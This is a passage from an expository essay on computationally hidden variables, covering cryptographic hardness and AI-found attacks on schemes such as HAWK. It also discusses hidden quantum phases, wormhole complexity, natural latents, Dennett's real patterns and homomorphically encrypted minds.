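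By the same calculation, searching all 128-bit seeds would need only about 10¹⁶ joules, less than the world generates as electricity in an hour. The minimum energy requirement therefore gives a 128-bit seed very little protection. A real search would use far more energy, because real machines far exceed Landauer's minimum and testing one seed takes many operations. But the obstacle is time and equipment, and thermodynamics doesn't rule out the search.

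Landauer's limit does not strictly forbid the larger search either. It applies to steps that erase information, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can avoid erasing anything by running its intermediate calculations backwards once it has used their results. In principle, such a reversible computer could use as little energy per step as its designer liked, if it ran slowly enough, but it would still have to perform every step. A machine testing 10¹⁸ keys a second for ten billion years would test about 3 × 10³⁵ keys. Finishing the search in that time would therefore require nearly 4 × 10⁴¹ machines, which at one gram each would have more than a hundred million times the mass of the Sun.

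A quantum computer changes these figures too. Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm needs only about the square root of the number of possibilities, so 2²⁵⁶ trials become roughly 2¹²⁸ steps. All these figures also assume that attackers have to search, but a flaw in the cipher may let them avoid most of the search, and limits on energy don't rule that out.

### Assumptions that have failed

In 1977 the inventors of RSA offered a prize for decoding a message protected by a 129-digit product of two primes. One estimate at the time was that factoring such a number would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored this one in 1994, after about eight months, using some 1,600 computers and much better methods.

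Also in 1994, Peter Shor found a polynomial-time algorithm for factoring on a quantum computer. It works by finding the length of a repeating pattern. To factor 21, take the powers of 2 and keep the remainders on division by 21, which are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1 and then repeat. The pattern has length 6, and the remainder halfway through it is 8. Since 8² leaves remainder 1, the product (8 − 1)(8 + 1) = 7 × 9 is a multiple of 21. Here 7 is a factor of 21, and 9 shares the factor 3 with it. Some starting numbers fail, so the algorithm may have to try more than one. For a 600-digit number, the pattern is far too long for a conventional computer to find, but a quantum computer can find its length efficiently. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a quantum computer large enough to factor numbers of that size this way.

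The prospect of such machines led the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to look for replacements. One candidate, SIKE, reached the fourth round of the search before Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022 using an ordinary computer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the attack takes an hour on a laptop. SIKE hid a secret route between two elliptic curves, which are defined by a certain kind of cubic equation. To let both parties reach the same secret, each also published where its route carried certain points, and the attack exploited this extra information. Nobody has published a comparably fast general method for finding such a route from the curves alone.

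### Attacks found by AI systems in 2026

HAWK, a newer candidate for digital signatures, had passed two rounds of expert review when Anthropic announced a much faster attack on it in July 2026. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher. Earlier work had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make an attack possible, and the model found such a symmetry.

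For HAWK-256, a small version published as a target for attackers, the estimated work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) reports that the code recovers a key in under four hours on a 96-core server. For the two full-size versions, the estimates fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸², so both remain impractical to attack. The exponents fell by 28% to 41%, less than the halving of key strength that Anthropic describes. The attack still takes exponential time, and larger keys would restore the lost security, but they would also remove much of the reason for using HAWK.

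Anthropic's second result is a faster attack on seven-round AES. The model removed a guess with 256 possibilities from an existing attack, making it 200 to 800 times faster in theory. An attacker would still need the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their choosing, which would take more than a million years to collect at a billion billion a second. The company has also reported an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a lightweight cipher. It runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, whereas the best earlier attack needed 2⁸⁶ steps. The company was still working out the details when it announced the result.

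The cryptographer Matthew Green gives an outside assessment in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026). He takes the HAWK attack seriously because anyone can run the code and watch it recover a key. He considers the AES result a small step, and points out that nobody can run that attack to confirm the speedup. The HAWK attack worries him because it combined well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. He thinks too few people have studied the problems behind public-key cryptography, even factoring, for anyone to be sure no better attacks exist. He is more confident about ciphers like AES, which designers deliberately make messy and hard to untangle.

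Fluri and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, tested five AI models on a wider range of schemes. The models broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 schemes that already had practical attacks. Another 142 schemes had no known practical attack, and the models broke between 6 and 12 of these at full strength. Some of these attacks exploited gaps in a specification or mistakes in code. Others exploited flaws in the design, and two models independently found a way to recover the full 128-bit key of a scheme called SpoC. Most of the 142 were rejected competition entries, and some had received little attention from human experts.

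No AI system has publicly broken a widely used cipher, but these results weaken one reason for confidence. A scheme's survival is evidence that it is hard to break only in proportion to the effort people have put into attacking it, and much of that work now takes little effort.

### What intractability depends on

In July 2026, HAWK-256 went from probably safe against an attacker with one server to breakable in an afternoon, although its keys had not changed. A better factoring method or a large enough quantum computer could also make the digit on the card feasible to compute, and the person who kept the primes could always compute it easily. Calling a concept intractable is therefore a claim about an observer with a certain amount of computing time, kind of machine and side information. Without a proof, it is also a prediction about which methods people will discover.

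A proof that P = NP would not remove every practical difficulty. Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, quotes the cryptographer Nicky Mouha as saying that almost all cryptography would then be breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice. The proof might not supply an algorithm, or might supply one that runs in polynomial time but is far too slow to use.

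A faster machine or a better algorithm would not help anyone break a one-time pad, because the ciphertext holds no information about the message. Even in Algorithmica, two people who had met beforehand to exchange a pad could send each other secret messages.

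## Do such concepts occur in nature, or only in systems built to keep secrets?

Nearly every hidden variable described so far was hidden on purpose. Cryptographers pick their keys at random, search their designs for leaks and repair the ones they find. Many designs fail anyway, and even AES is easy to break with half its rounds removed. No one designs physical processes to hide anything or checks them for leaks, so it would be surprising if they produced good ciphers by accident.

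Natural phenomena that are hard to predict are usually hard because evidence is missing, not because the computation would take too long. Forecasters cannot say whether it will rain in Paris two months from now because small errors in today's measurements grow until the forecast is useless. More computing time would not make the measurements more accurate. Looking random is also not enough to conceal information, since a few steps of the cellular automaton rule 30 look random but are easy to undo.

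This is a good reason to expect computationally hidden variables to be rare in nature, but they could still occur. A variable can become hidden without anyone intending to hide it, though this requires a process that mixes information thoroughly, some randomness that the observer doesn't know, and a variable that survives the mixing. Physicists have described systems that meet these conditions, and in the best-studied case the hidden variable is a very ordinary physical concept.

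### What a phase of matter is

Ice, water and steam are phases of matter, and so are the magnetised and unmagnetised states of iron. In the simplest model of a magnet, each atom is a small arrow that points up or down, and neighbouring arrows have less energy when they point the same way. In a hot magnet, thermal motion keeps the arrows disordered, and only nearby ones tend to match. Below a critical temperature, most arrows line up across the whole magnet. A phase is an abstraction in the sense used here because it replaces a list of every arrow's direction with one label.

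Flipping every arrow at once leaves this model's energy unchanged, so the flip is a symmetry. Physicists say that a cold magnet breaks this symmetry, because it must end up pointing either up or down, and they call the disordered phase trivial.

Each phase has a fixed-point state, its simplest member, which has no local detail. For the ordered magnet, this is a row of arrows that all point up or all point down, with equal probability. Two states belong to the same phase if a short sequence of local steps can turn each into the other. Each step must act only on neighbouring particles and respect the symmetry. Influence travels only a short way in such a sequence, so the steps can rearrange local detail but cannot create or destroy order that spans the whole system. The correlation range, ξ, is how far influence spreads in the steps that produce a state from its fixed point, which is roughly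 the distance over which the state's local details depend on one another.

### A magnet in disguise

*Hardness of recognizing phases of matter* (Schuster, Kufel and colleagues, 2026) proves that no efficient algorithm can recognise the phase of every state. The main theorem concerns quantum states, but a version for ordinary probabilities is easier to follow.

The construction starts with the fixed point of the ordered magnet and puts a fresh random bit beside each arrow, which adds noise without changing the phase. It then divides the row into patches of, say, 64 arrows and their 64 random bits, and applies a secret permutation to each patch. The permutation is a reversible rule that replaces the patch's 128-bit string with another. Flipping the arrows before the permutation has the same effect as flipping them afterwards. Apart from this symmetry, the permutations are pseudorandom, so no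 computationally bounded observer without the key can tell them from random ones.

No influence passes between patches, so the system is still in the ordered phase. Someone with the keys can reverse the permutation on each patch, see whether its arrows originally pointed up or down, and confirm that all the patches agree. To an observer with limited computing power and no keys, the samples look like coin tosses, which belong to the trivial phase.

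The random bits are essential to this. Without them, each patch would show only two strings, and an observer would soon notice that a certain string in one patch always came with a certain string in another. The random bits give each patch 2⁶⁵ possible strings, so the chance that a given patch shows the same string twice in a million samples is less than one in ten million.

The samples still determine the phase. If each patch has a 128-bit key, an observer with unlimited time could try all 2¹²⁸ keys on one patch. A wrong key would turn a sample into 64 matching arrows with probability about 2⁻⁶³, so three samples would almost certainly eliminate every wrong key.

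### Hiding quantum phases

In the quantum version, an observer receives many copies of an unknown state of n quantum bits (qubits) and can examine them with a quantum computer. A unitary, which is a reversible quantum operation, disguises the state. A pseudorandom unitary is a quantum circuit that is chosen by a secret key and runs quickly. No polynomial-time quantum computation can distinguish it from a completely random unitary, so any state it acts on looks random.

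An ordinary pseudorandom unitary may carry influence across the whole system, which could change the phase. Schuster and colleagues therefore place the qubits in a line and apply small pseudorandom unitaries to groups of 2ξ neighbours. They stagger these in two layers, so that each unitary in the second layer overlaps two in the first. Influence then spreads only over a distance proportional to ξ, and the phase stays the same.

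The surprising part is that two layers are enough to make the entire state look random. Schuster and colleagues prove that small random unitaries which overlap act almost like one large one, provided that

ξ ≥ log₂(nk²|G|/ε).

Here k is the number of copies the observer may examine, |G| is the number of symmetry operations, and ε is the allowed error. For 1,000 qubits, 1,000 copies, two symmetry operations (flipping every qubit and doing nothing) and an error of 1%, a ξ of 38 is enough. The small unitaries can then be pseudorandom instead of truly random.

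They must also respect the symmetry. A flip leaves even quantum states unchanged and reverses the sign of odd ones. A symmetric operation cannot mix the two classes, so the construction uses a separate pseudorandom unitary for each.

To finish the proof, we disguise the fixed-point states of the trivial phase and of some other phase. No efficient computation can tell either disguised state from a random symmetric state, so none can tell the two from each other. The proof assumes that no quantum algorithm can solve learning with errors, the relative of noisy parity, in less than exponential time.

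Physicists normally identify a phase by measuring an order parameter, such as how closely distant arrows align. A disguised state still has an order parameter, but it is a sum of exponentially many terms, each acting on up to about ξ qubits. Its overlap with any simple measurement shrinks exponentially as ξ grows.

The time needed to recognise the phase therefore grows exponentially with ξ. This bound can't be raised much, because known algorithms can reconstruct the state region by region in time that is also exponential in ξ. If the work is about 2^ξ steps and ξ = log₂ n, it takes n steps, which is feasible. But if ξ grows faster than log n, the work grows faster than any polynomial. For example, if ξ = (log₂ n)², the work is n^(log₂ n) steps, which for 1,024 qubits is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

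The theorem covers symmetry-breaking phases and subtler quantum phases that exist only while a symmetry holds. It applies to any discrete symmetry that acts on each particle separately, in any number of dimensions. Earlier work established similar hardness for topological order, in which the pattern of entanglement across the whole system defines the phase.

### Why familiar phases are still easy to recognise

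People recognise liquids, solids and magnets every day, and Schuster and colleagues stress that their result doesn't conflict with this. The result is a worst-case one about some of the states in each phase. A randomly chosen member of the disguised family is hard to recognise, but the researchers designed that family to be hard.

A very cold material settles close to its ground state, the state with the lowest energy. The formula for a system's energy is called its Hamiltonian, and in the standard models of materials each term of the Hamiltonian involves only a few neighbouring particles. The most important limit is that the disguised states, though also ground states, have Hamiltonians whose terms each involve about ξ particles at once. Strengthening the disguise makes the interactions less like those in real materials.

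A Hamiltonian with only pairwise interactions can still have a ground state with a very long correlation range, ξ. The main question Schuster and colleagues leave open is whether such a state can hide its phase. Physicists have theoretical reasons to think that many cannot. Near a phase transition, they expect the magnetisation of a chain of quantum magnets to shrink only as a power of ξ. In the simplest chain, it falls roughly as ξ^(−1/8). When ξ is 1,000, about 40% of the full magnetisation remains, which a modest number of measurements would reveal. But nobody has proved that ground states in general behave this way.

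A related result comes closer to realistic interactions. In *Public-key pseudoentanglement and the hardness of learning ground state entanglement structure*, Bouland, Fefferman and colleagues (2023) show that it is intractable to tell whether the entanglement between two parts of a ground state grows with the number of particles in the parts or only with the length of the boundary between them. This holds even for an observer who has the full Hamiltonian, provided that learning with errors is hard. One version uses only interactions between near neighbours on a flat grid. However, they build these Hamiltonians by writing the steps of a chosen computation into the interactions, and they leave the hardness of recognising phases for future work.

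Whether a phase can be hidden this way also depends on the kind of symmetry. Discrete charges can appear and disappear locally in neutral combinations, so a shallow circuit can shuffle them well enough to look random. But electric charge comes from a continuous symmetry and has to travel from place to place. Earlier researchers proved that shallow pseudorandom unitaries are impossible in systems with such a symmetry, and also in systems with time-reversal symmetry. This method therefore can't hide phases in those systems, but the phases may still be hard to recognise.

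Crystals raise a similar problem, because their structure repeats every few atoms. Schuster and colleagues can make a disguise that repeats every 2ξ sites along the line, but they don't know whether a shorter repeat would work.

The theorem therefore refutes the general claim that anyone who can examine a physical system freely can determine all its large-scale properties. It gives much weaker support to the idea that ordinary materials have properties that can't be determined this way, because in the proof the secret circuit comes from the person who prepares the state.

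### The volume of a wormhole

In another example from physics, the system's own dynamics would do most of the scrambling. This example relies on the AdS/CFT conjecture, which says that a certain kind of space with gravity, called the bulk, is equivalent to a quantum system without gravity on its boundary. A "dictionary" translates between the two descriptions. The bulk has a different geometry from our universe, but physicists study it because the boundary lets them describe quantum gravity precisely.

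Two regions of such a space can be joined by a wormhole whose volume grows steadily for an exponentially long time. Local measurements on the boundary quickly level off, so they can't correspond to the volume. Leonard Susskind proposed that the volume corresponds to circuit complexity, the smallest number of elementary operations needed to produce the boundary state from a simple starting state.

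In *Computational pseudorandomness, the wormhole growth paradox, and constraints on the AdS/CFT duality*, Bouland, Fefferman and Vazirani (2019) argue that nobody could feasibly compute the volume from the boundary state, whatever the volume corresponds to. They treat the boundary as a system of n qubits that scrambles information as it evolves. If it only scrambled, anyone who knew the Hamiltonian could run the evolution backwards and see how long it took to reach the start. Bouland and colleagues therefore interrupt the evolution with occasional "shocks", each a one-qubit operation chosen at random from four. After 64 shocks, there are 4⁶⁴ = 2¹²⁸ possible histories, as many as there are seeds for the box. The shocks barely affect the volume. The design resembles ciphers like AES, which alternate between key-dependent steps and fixed scrambling steps.

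If the disguise works, no efficient computation can distinguish boundary states that have evolved for a time of about n² from those that have evolved for about n³. In the bulk, however, the wormhole that has evolved for longer is about n times as large as the other. If observers stood in a line along a wormhole and each tried to signal to the next before reaching the singularity, where the wormhole's interior ends, the number of successful signals would roughly measure its size. Real observers could never pool their results, but a computer simulating the bulk could count the signals.

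If the dictionary and the simulation were both efficient, one could translate a boundary state into the bulk, simulate the observers and learn the volume. One could then efficiently distinguish boundary states that should be computationally indistinguishable. Bouland and colleagues conclude that either the dictionary takes exponential time to apply or quantum gravity violates the quantum extended Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate every physical process.

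They prove the central step only for a toy model, in which a random permutation of bit strings replaces the black hole's evolution. In this model, an observer who can run the permutation forwards and backwards must use it at least about 2^(ℓ/2) times to detect a pattern of ℓ shocks. They sketch a proof for random quantum evolution and offer a conjecture for the actual boundary theory. An observer who knew the Hamiltonian could also learn about the shocks by measuring energy, but they argue that this would take many more copies of the state than estimating the volume does.

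Susskind accepted the mismatch between the two descriptions. *Horizons Protect Church-Turing* (Susskind, 2020) argues that an observer who jumped into a black hole could find out almost at once whether its complexity was rising or falling, but working this out from outside would take exponential time. She couldn't efficiently report the answer, so the quantum-extended Church-Turing thesis would still hold for everyone who stayed outside.

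Yoshida (2020), in *Remarks on Black Hole Complexity Puzzle*, replies that the observer's own gravity would disturb the interior so much that the shortcut would fail. He adds that nobody could place a line of observers along the wormhole without already knowing its shape. Susskind's argument implies that a quantity can be easy for one observer to measure and intractable for another to compute. If Yoshida is right, the quantity may be hard for everybody, and the wormhole is no longer an example of a simple observation replacing an intractable calculation.

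Later work has weakened Susskind's original proposal more than the argument about concealment. *On the reconstruction map in JT gravity* (2025) finds that the average length of a wormhole doesn't grow steadily in a simplified two-dimensional model of gravity, which makes the match with circuit complexity uncertain. But the argument about concealment doesn't depend on that match, as the review *Quantum complexity in gravity, quantum field theory, and quantum information science* (2025) also notes.

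Concealment may not require a black hole either. In *Holographic pseudoentanglement and the complexity of the AdS/CFT dictionary* (2024), Akers, Bouland and colleagues take any two bulk geometries and construct boundary states that approximately match the entanglement pattern expected of each. Without the key, no efficient quantum algorithm can tell which geometry a state belongs to. They compare this with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it. Similarly, an operation on the bulk might be easy to carry out from the boundary even when the geometry is infeasible to determine. Their constructions use simplified models that lack some properties of real boundary theories.

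In all these cases, a person still supplies the secret. Stray matter falling into a black hole could conceivably serve as the shocks, but a natural example would also require the unproved conjecture about scrambling to be true.

### Do redundant traces make a concept easy to read?

A more general reason to expect useful concepts to be readable is that they tend to leave traces in many places. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* uses the example of a gear. An observer can work out the gear's rotation from any chunk of its metal, while the jiggling of the atoms in one chunk doesn't help predict the jiggling far away. Each trace of a concept gives an observer another chance to read it. If a variable left 1,000 traces, and each had an independent 1% chance of being easy to read, the chance that at least one was easy would be 99.996%. A natural process would have to scramble every trace to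 hide such a variable.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make the idea of redundancy precise. A natural latent is a variable that can be read off each of several parts of the world and that accounts for all the dependence between those parts. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is their standard example. Each large chunk of the gas has the same temperature, and once we know it, the detailed state of one chunk tells us nothing about another. In their approximate version, the uncertainty that remains about the variable L after seeing any one part Xᵢ must be small:

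H(L | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i.

Two agents can make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different internal variables. If one agent's variable is a natural latent, it must be a function of whatever variable the other uses to account for the dependence between parts of the observations. Translating between their concepts is therefore possible in principle.

However, H is Shannon entropy, so "can be read off" assumes unlimited computing time. The disguised magnet meets both conditions exactly. When the permutations are fixed, any one patch determines whether the original arrows pointed up or down. Given that direction, the patches are independent, because each has its own random bits. The direction is therefore a perfect natural latent, but an observer with limited computing time cannot read it from one patch or from all of them together.

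This doesn't contradict the theorem. One agent might use the whole string in the first patch as its variable. The direction of the arrows is a function of that string, but computing the function requires the key. The theorem also assumes that both agents already predict the observations correctly. A bounded learner without the keys would never do so, because it would mistake the samples for coin tosses.

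A similar problem affects Wentworth's Telephone theorem, which concerns the information that survives a long chain of steps. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* points out that the theorem doesn't limit the size of the surviving summary, and that it also applies to chains that preserve everything. If every link in a chain applied a one-way permutation, all the information would reach the far end, but an observer there with limited computing power could not recover the original message.

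The argument from redundancy therefore depends on whether the traces reach us by different routes. In the disguised magnet they don't, because the same kind of scrambling affects every patch, so a thousand patches are no better than one. An ordinary bar magnet turns a compass needle, picks up paper clips and induces a current when someone moves it through a coil. A process that garbled one of these effects would probably leave the others alone. It is therefore unlikely that many of the concepts people rely on are hidden in nature.

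Scientists can only build theories around variables they have detected, so their success is weak evidence about how many they have missed. If a natural process hid a variable well, the data would look like noise, and scientists would have no obvious reason to investigate further.

### Secrets that people put into the world

The world now contains many computationally hidden variables because people put them there. When a phone opens a secure website, the phone and the site exchange public messages to agree on a key, then encrypt what they send with a cipher such as AES. A complete recording of the connection generally determines the text, because it includes both the public messages and the encrypted data. An eavesdropper can still learn something from the timing and length of the messages, but if the encryption is sound, the contents look random.

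Encrypted radio signals are as much a part of the physical world as sunlight. Someone who modelled every radio wave in a city would meet a huge number of variables that the signals determine but that no observer with limited computing power could recover from the signals alone. The fact that only agents build ciphers explains where these variables come from, but it is no reason to leave them out of a description of the world.

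Most of these variables also leave readable traces elsewhere. The text of an encrypted message appears on a screen at one end and may change what its reader does next, and a bank transfer alters two balances. Encryption protects only the copy in transit, so an observer who can see the screen doesn't need to break the cipher. With homomorphic encryption, the computer doing the work handles only encrypted data from start to finish, so it has no readable copy to observe. In principle, the program it runs could be a simulation of a mind.

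## Is a pattern real if no one can extract it?

Suppose the maker of the first box burns the only record of the seed. The program G would still produce the tape from the right 128-bit seed, but nobody could feasibly find that seed. On one view, a pattern is real if it gives some observer a shorter description of the data or better predictions. On another, it is real if it is a definite function of the facts, whether or not anyone can compute it. The choice between these views matters little for a tape, but it would matter more if the hidden pattern were somebody's thoughts.

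### Patterns that save effort

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives a well-known version of the first view in *Real Patterns* (1991). His subject is whether beliefs are real, but he begins with pictures made of 900 dots. Each shows a row of black bars with some amount of random noise added. Copying a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full copy, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

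The seed passes this test. Copying out a thousand tapes takes 1,024,000 bits, while describing them by their seeds takes only 128,000 bits plus one copy of G. For a single tape, the description may be no shorter than the tape itself, because it has to include G as well as the seed.

Dennett also uses a betting test. Two people may see different patterns in the same data, and if both get rich by betting on what comes next, both patterns are real. Someone with the seed would win every bet on the tape, while a bounded observer without it would at best break even at fair odds. Dennett also finds something self-contradictory in the idea of an "indiscernible pattern", because a pattern is by definition something an observer might recognise. So the tape's pattern is real by his definition, but his remarks about recognition make that doubtful.

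His noisiest picture has the same problem. He treats its bars as lost because listing all the exceptions would take as long as copying the dots. But the noise came from a pseudorandom generator, and he says in a footnote that anyone with a description of such a generator could reproduce its output. A large enough picture of this noise would therefore contain a pattern by his definition, though nobody looking at the dots would suspect it.

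### Patterns as functions of the facts

The second view gives a steadier answer, because the tape determines the seed whether or not someone burns a piece of paper in another room. But this view counts far too many things as patterns. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ different yes-or-no functions of their state, nearly all of them useless. Dennett's example is the centre of the smallest sphere containing every sock he has ever lost. This point is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but it has no use in science.

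He separates the question of whether such abstract objects exist from the question of which ones deserve a place in a theory. This removes much of the disagreement about the seed. Statements about its value are true or false, but anyone who doesn't have the seed can't include it in their working theory.

Unlike the lost-sock centre, the seed would let anyone who received it immediately predict the whole tape. This suggests a compromise, which is to count a pattern as real if a short key would make it easy to use, whether or not anyone has the key. The key has to be short because anyone can easily predict a string of coin tosses if they already have a copy of it.

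### The waterfall that plays chess

Philosophers have had a similar debate about which computations a physical system performs. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any object can count as running almost any program. For example, suppose a waterfall has a thousand possible starting states, each of which leads to a different final state. An observer could let each starting state stand for a chess position and label the final state that follows it with a good move in that position. Under these labels, the waterfall plays chess. The conclusion is that computation depends on an observer's interpretation, so a mind cannot simply be a computation.

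The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, replies by imagining someone who wants to use the waterfall to play chess. This person needs fast ways to turn a position into a starting state and to read a move from the final state. But to label the waterfall's states as chess positions, they must already have worked out the moves. Aaronson conjectures that any chess program that consults a waterfall can be replaced by one that plays equally well without it, using similar time and memory. If so, the waterfall has nothing to do with chess, whoever observes it.

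The choice of labels can also hide computational work in more familiar problems. Aaronson points out that factoring would be trivial if every number were given as a product of primes.

Complexity theorists face the same difficulty when they compare problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. They ask whether a translator with access to answers to one problem could solve another. If the translator can run any polynomial-time algorithm, it can solve the second problem without using the answers, so all these problems count as equally hard. Theorists therefore restrict the translator, often to about log n bits of working memory for an n-bit input. Aaronson applies this lesson to the waterfall, arguing that an equivalence between two computations means something only if the translator is too weak to perform either by itself.

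Another proposal is to judge an interpretation by its length. In *Really Real Patterns*, Tyler Millhouse argues that when a system properly instantiates a pattern, a short program can interpret it as doing so. This excludes a long list of arbitrary labels, but shortness alone would not exclude the waterfall. A chess engine can fit in a few kilobytes, so a short translator could work backwards from the waterfall's final state to the starting position, run the engine and report its move. The engine would then have computed the move, and the waterfall would only have stored the position.

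### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, makes these questions harder. As *Representation biases* (2025) explains, each step produces an encrypted result that decrypts to the result of the same step in the original computation.

A simplified version of a scheme that Marten van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 shows how this can work. The secret key is an odd number, say 101. Someone with the key encrypts a bit by adding a random multiple of the key and twice a small random number. The bit 1 might become 1 + 101×7 + 2×2 = 712, and the bit 0 might become 0 + 101×4 + 2×3 = 410. They decrypt the result by dividing it by 101 and checking whether the remainder is odd or even.

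A computer without the key can add the two encrypted numbers to get 1,122. The sum leaves remainder 11 when divided by the key, which is odd, so it decrypts to 1, the sum of 1 and 0. The computer can also multiply the encrypted numbers to get 291,920. The product leaves remainder 30, which is even, so it decrypts to 0, the product of 1 and 0. Any computation on bits can be built from additions and multiplications like these. Real schemes use much larger numbers.

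The random parts, or noise, grow with each operation. If the computer multiplies the last result by 712 again, the remainder should be 30 × 5 = 150, but this is more than 101, so it wraps round to 49. Because 49 is odd, the result decrypts to 1 instead of the correct answer, 0. Craig Gentry solved this problem in 2009. His method gives the computer an encrypted copy of the secret key, which it uses to run the decryption procedure on the encrypted numbers. The output is a new encryption of the same bit with less noise.

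Quantum computers might threaten such schemes. Aaronson's *My long, complexity-theoretic journey* mentions an earlier proof that a quantum computer could break any deterministic fully homomorphic scheme. The proof doesn't apply to Gentry's scheme, which uses randomness, so a bit has many possible encryptions.

### A mind whose key is gone

*Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a 2014 talk by Aaronson, describes a thought experiment by his former student Andy Drucker. Someone runs a homomorphically encrypted simulation of your brain and hides the only decryption key in another galaxy. To everyone in this galaxy, the computer seems to be shuffling meaningless strings. Aaronson asked whether it would nevertheless be producing your consciousness.

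In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (2025), Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata, turned this into a step-by-step argument. She assumes that each physical state of the universe comes with exactly one mental state, by which she mainly means a set of facts about what minds believe. She also assumes that a digital computer can be conscious, and that some homomorphic encryption is secure against any physically possible computer.

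She first encrypts a conscious simulation but leaves the key beside the computer. Anyone can still decrypt the results, so the encryption is like an extra layer of software. She then imagines a company that encrypts its simulated workers to get their work without any experience of working. The workers might write papers about consciousness, and it would be strange to claim that no consciousness had gone into those papers.

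Next, she moves the key away a centimetre at a time until it is a light-year from the computer. If the mind vanished at some distance, someone could run the program with the key beyond that distance, then bring the key back and decrypt the results of a conscious process that had never happened.

Finally, she destroys the key. The computer behaves exactly as before, and it would be odd for a mind to depend on a distant event that has no effect on it. It would also be odd if somebody could make the mind conscious by later guessing the key.

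A participant in a 2014 LessWrong discussion of Aaronson's talk makes a similar argument. In the thought experiment, two encrypted minds have the same design, and one of them produces a convincing proof that it is conscious. The other mind's key gets wet and stops working. The participant concludes that the second mind is still conscious, although it can no longer prove it.

Destroying the decryption key doesn't necessarily destroy the information it contained. In a scheme like Gentry's, the computer still holds the encrypted copy and the public key, which together generally determine the secret key, much as the tape determines the seed. Another participant notes that without the public key, the computer could perform only a few more operations.

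### Three outcomes

If each of Taylor's steps is right, there is a function h that maps the physical state to the mental state, but no polynomial-time computation can evaluate it, even on a quantum computer. The encrypted mind would know what it believes, but an observer who knew the position of every particle could not feasibly work out those beliefs. Taylor says that mind here exceeds physics "epistemically", meaning in what can be known.

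She then considers a second function, g, which maps the complete state of reality to the mental state. Reality may include more than physics describes, such as a computer running our universe as a simulation. She distinguishes three possibilities.

In the first, mind exceeds reality. Even an observer who knew everything real and had all of reality's computing power could not efficiently work out what the mind experiences. Taylor finds this unsatisfying because it seems as if an additional computation must be producing the experience, but that computation would have nowhere to take place.

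In the second, reality has more computing power than physics allows. People could simulate a world with very simple laws, where the inhabitants encrypt their messages with RSA, and then read those messages using a quantum computer outside the simulation. Our universe might likewise run on something that can break codes no machine inside it can break. But then it would be puzzling that we find ourselves in a universe with weaker computers.

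In the third, reality holds more information than physics does. High-level facts, including facts about minds, would exist alongside the facts about particles, so nobody would have to compute them from the particles. A description in terms of particles would lose a great deal for every observer except one with unlimited computing time, who would lose nothing.

Taylor thinks the second or third possibility is probably true. Either would mean that strict physicalism, the view that physical facts are the only facts, is false.

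### Is the first outcome so strange?

J Bostock, replying under the post, finds the first outcome the most intuitive. Knowing the full physical state of an ordinary brain might not let anyone compute its contents efficiently either. Another reply makes the same point about a rainbow's appearance, which physics determines even if nobody can feasibly calculate it from the particles.

These comparisons probably exaggerate how hard ordinary things are to read. Neuroscientists cannot yet read most of what a person is thinking, but there is no known reason it should take exponential time. They can also check their guesses against what the person sees, says and does. If the mind and its environment are both encrypted, those clues look random too.

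But the replies are right that facts can determine something without making it easy to compute. The product on the card determines the last digit of the smaller prime, and nobody concludes that the digit is something beyond what the card determines. Taylor could answer that a mind has access to its own beliefs, whereas the digit isn't aware of itself. Jason Resch had already raised this difficulty in a mailing list post, *Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2017). If the encrypted mind is conscious, we have to explain how it can access its own mental states without the key. Otherwise it is a philosophical zombie, which behaves like a conscious being but has no experiences, at least until someone decrypts it.

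The arithmetic above suggests an answer. The computer added 1 and 0 without decrypting either, and it could compute an encrypted thought about an encrypted memory in the same way. It carries out every step of the simulation with only a polynomial increase in work. Decrypting the results for outsiders is infeasible, but the mind doesn't need them decrypted. On this reading, the first outcome is less strange than its name suggests, because producing the experience requires no extra computation.

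Knowing all the facts is also different from being able to use them. Aaronson discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591 but have more trouble naming the prime factors of 1,591, although the two answers have the same content. Aaronson suggests that knowing often means having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. An observer who knew every physical fact could lack such a method for the encrypted mind without missing any fact.

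### Short maps and rejected steps

Adele Lopez, another commenter under Taylor's post, replaces the conscious mind with a simulated robot that has sensors and can reason about its surroundings. Many functions could connect physical states with what the robot "knows", and some of them are perverse. Lopez argues that in practice we can judge which functions to take seriously by how short their descriptions are. The right function for an encrypted robot could still have a fairly short description, since it would need only the function for the unencrypted robot, the decryption procedure and the key.

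This is a good reason to accept that the robot's knowledge is there, but a short map may take a very long time to apply. A program that tries every possible key doesn't need to contain the right one, so it may be shorter than a program that decrypts efficiently.

A participant in the 2014 discussion uses description length more radically, suggesting that an encrypted mind is conscious but that its weight falls exponentially with the length of the key. With a 128-bit key, its weight would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ of an unencrypted mind's. This avoids the puzzle but has a serious drawback. If moral importance followed this weight, Taylor's imaginary company could make its workers' suffering almost irrelevant by choosing a longer key, even though the workers would notice no difference.

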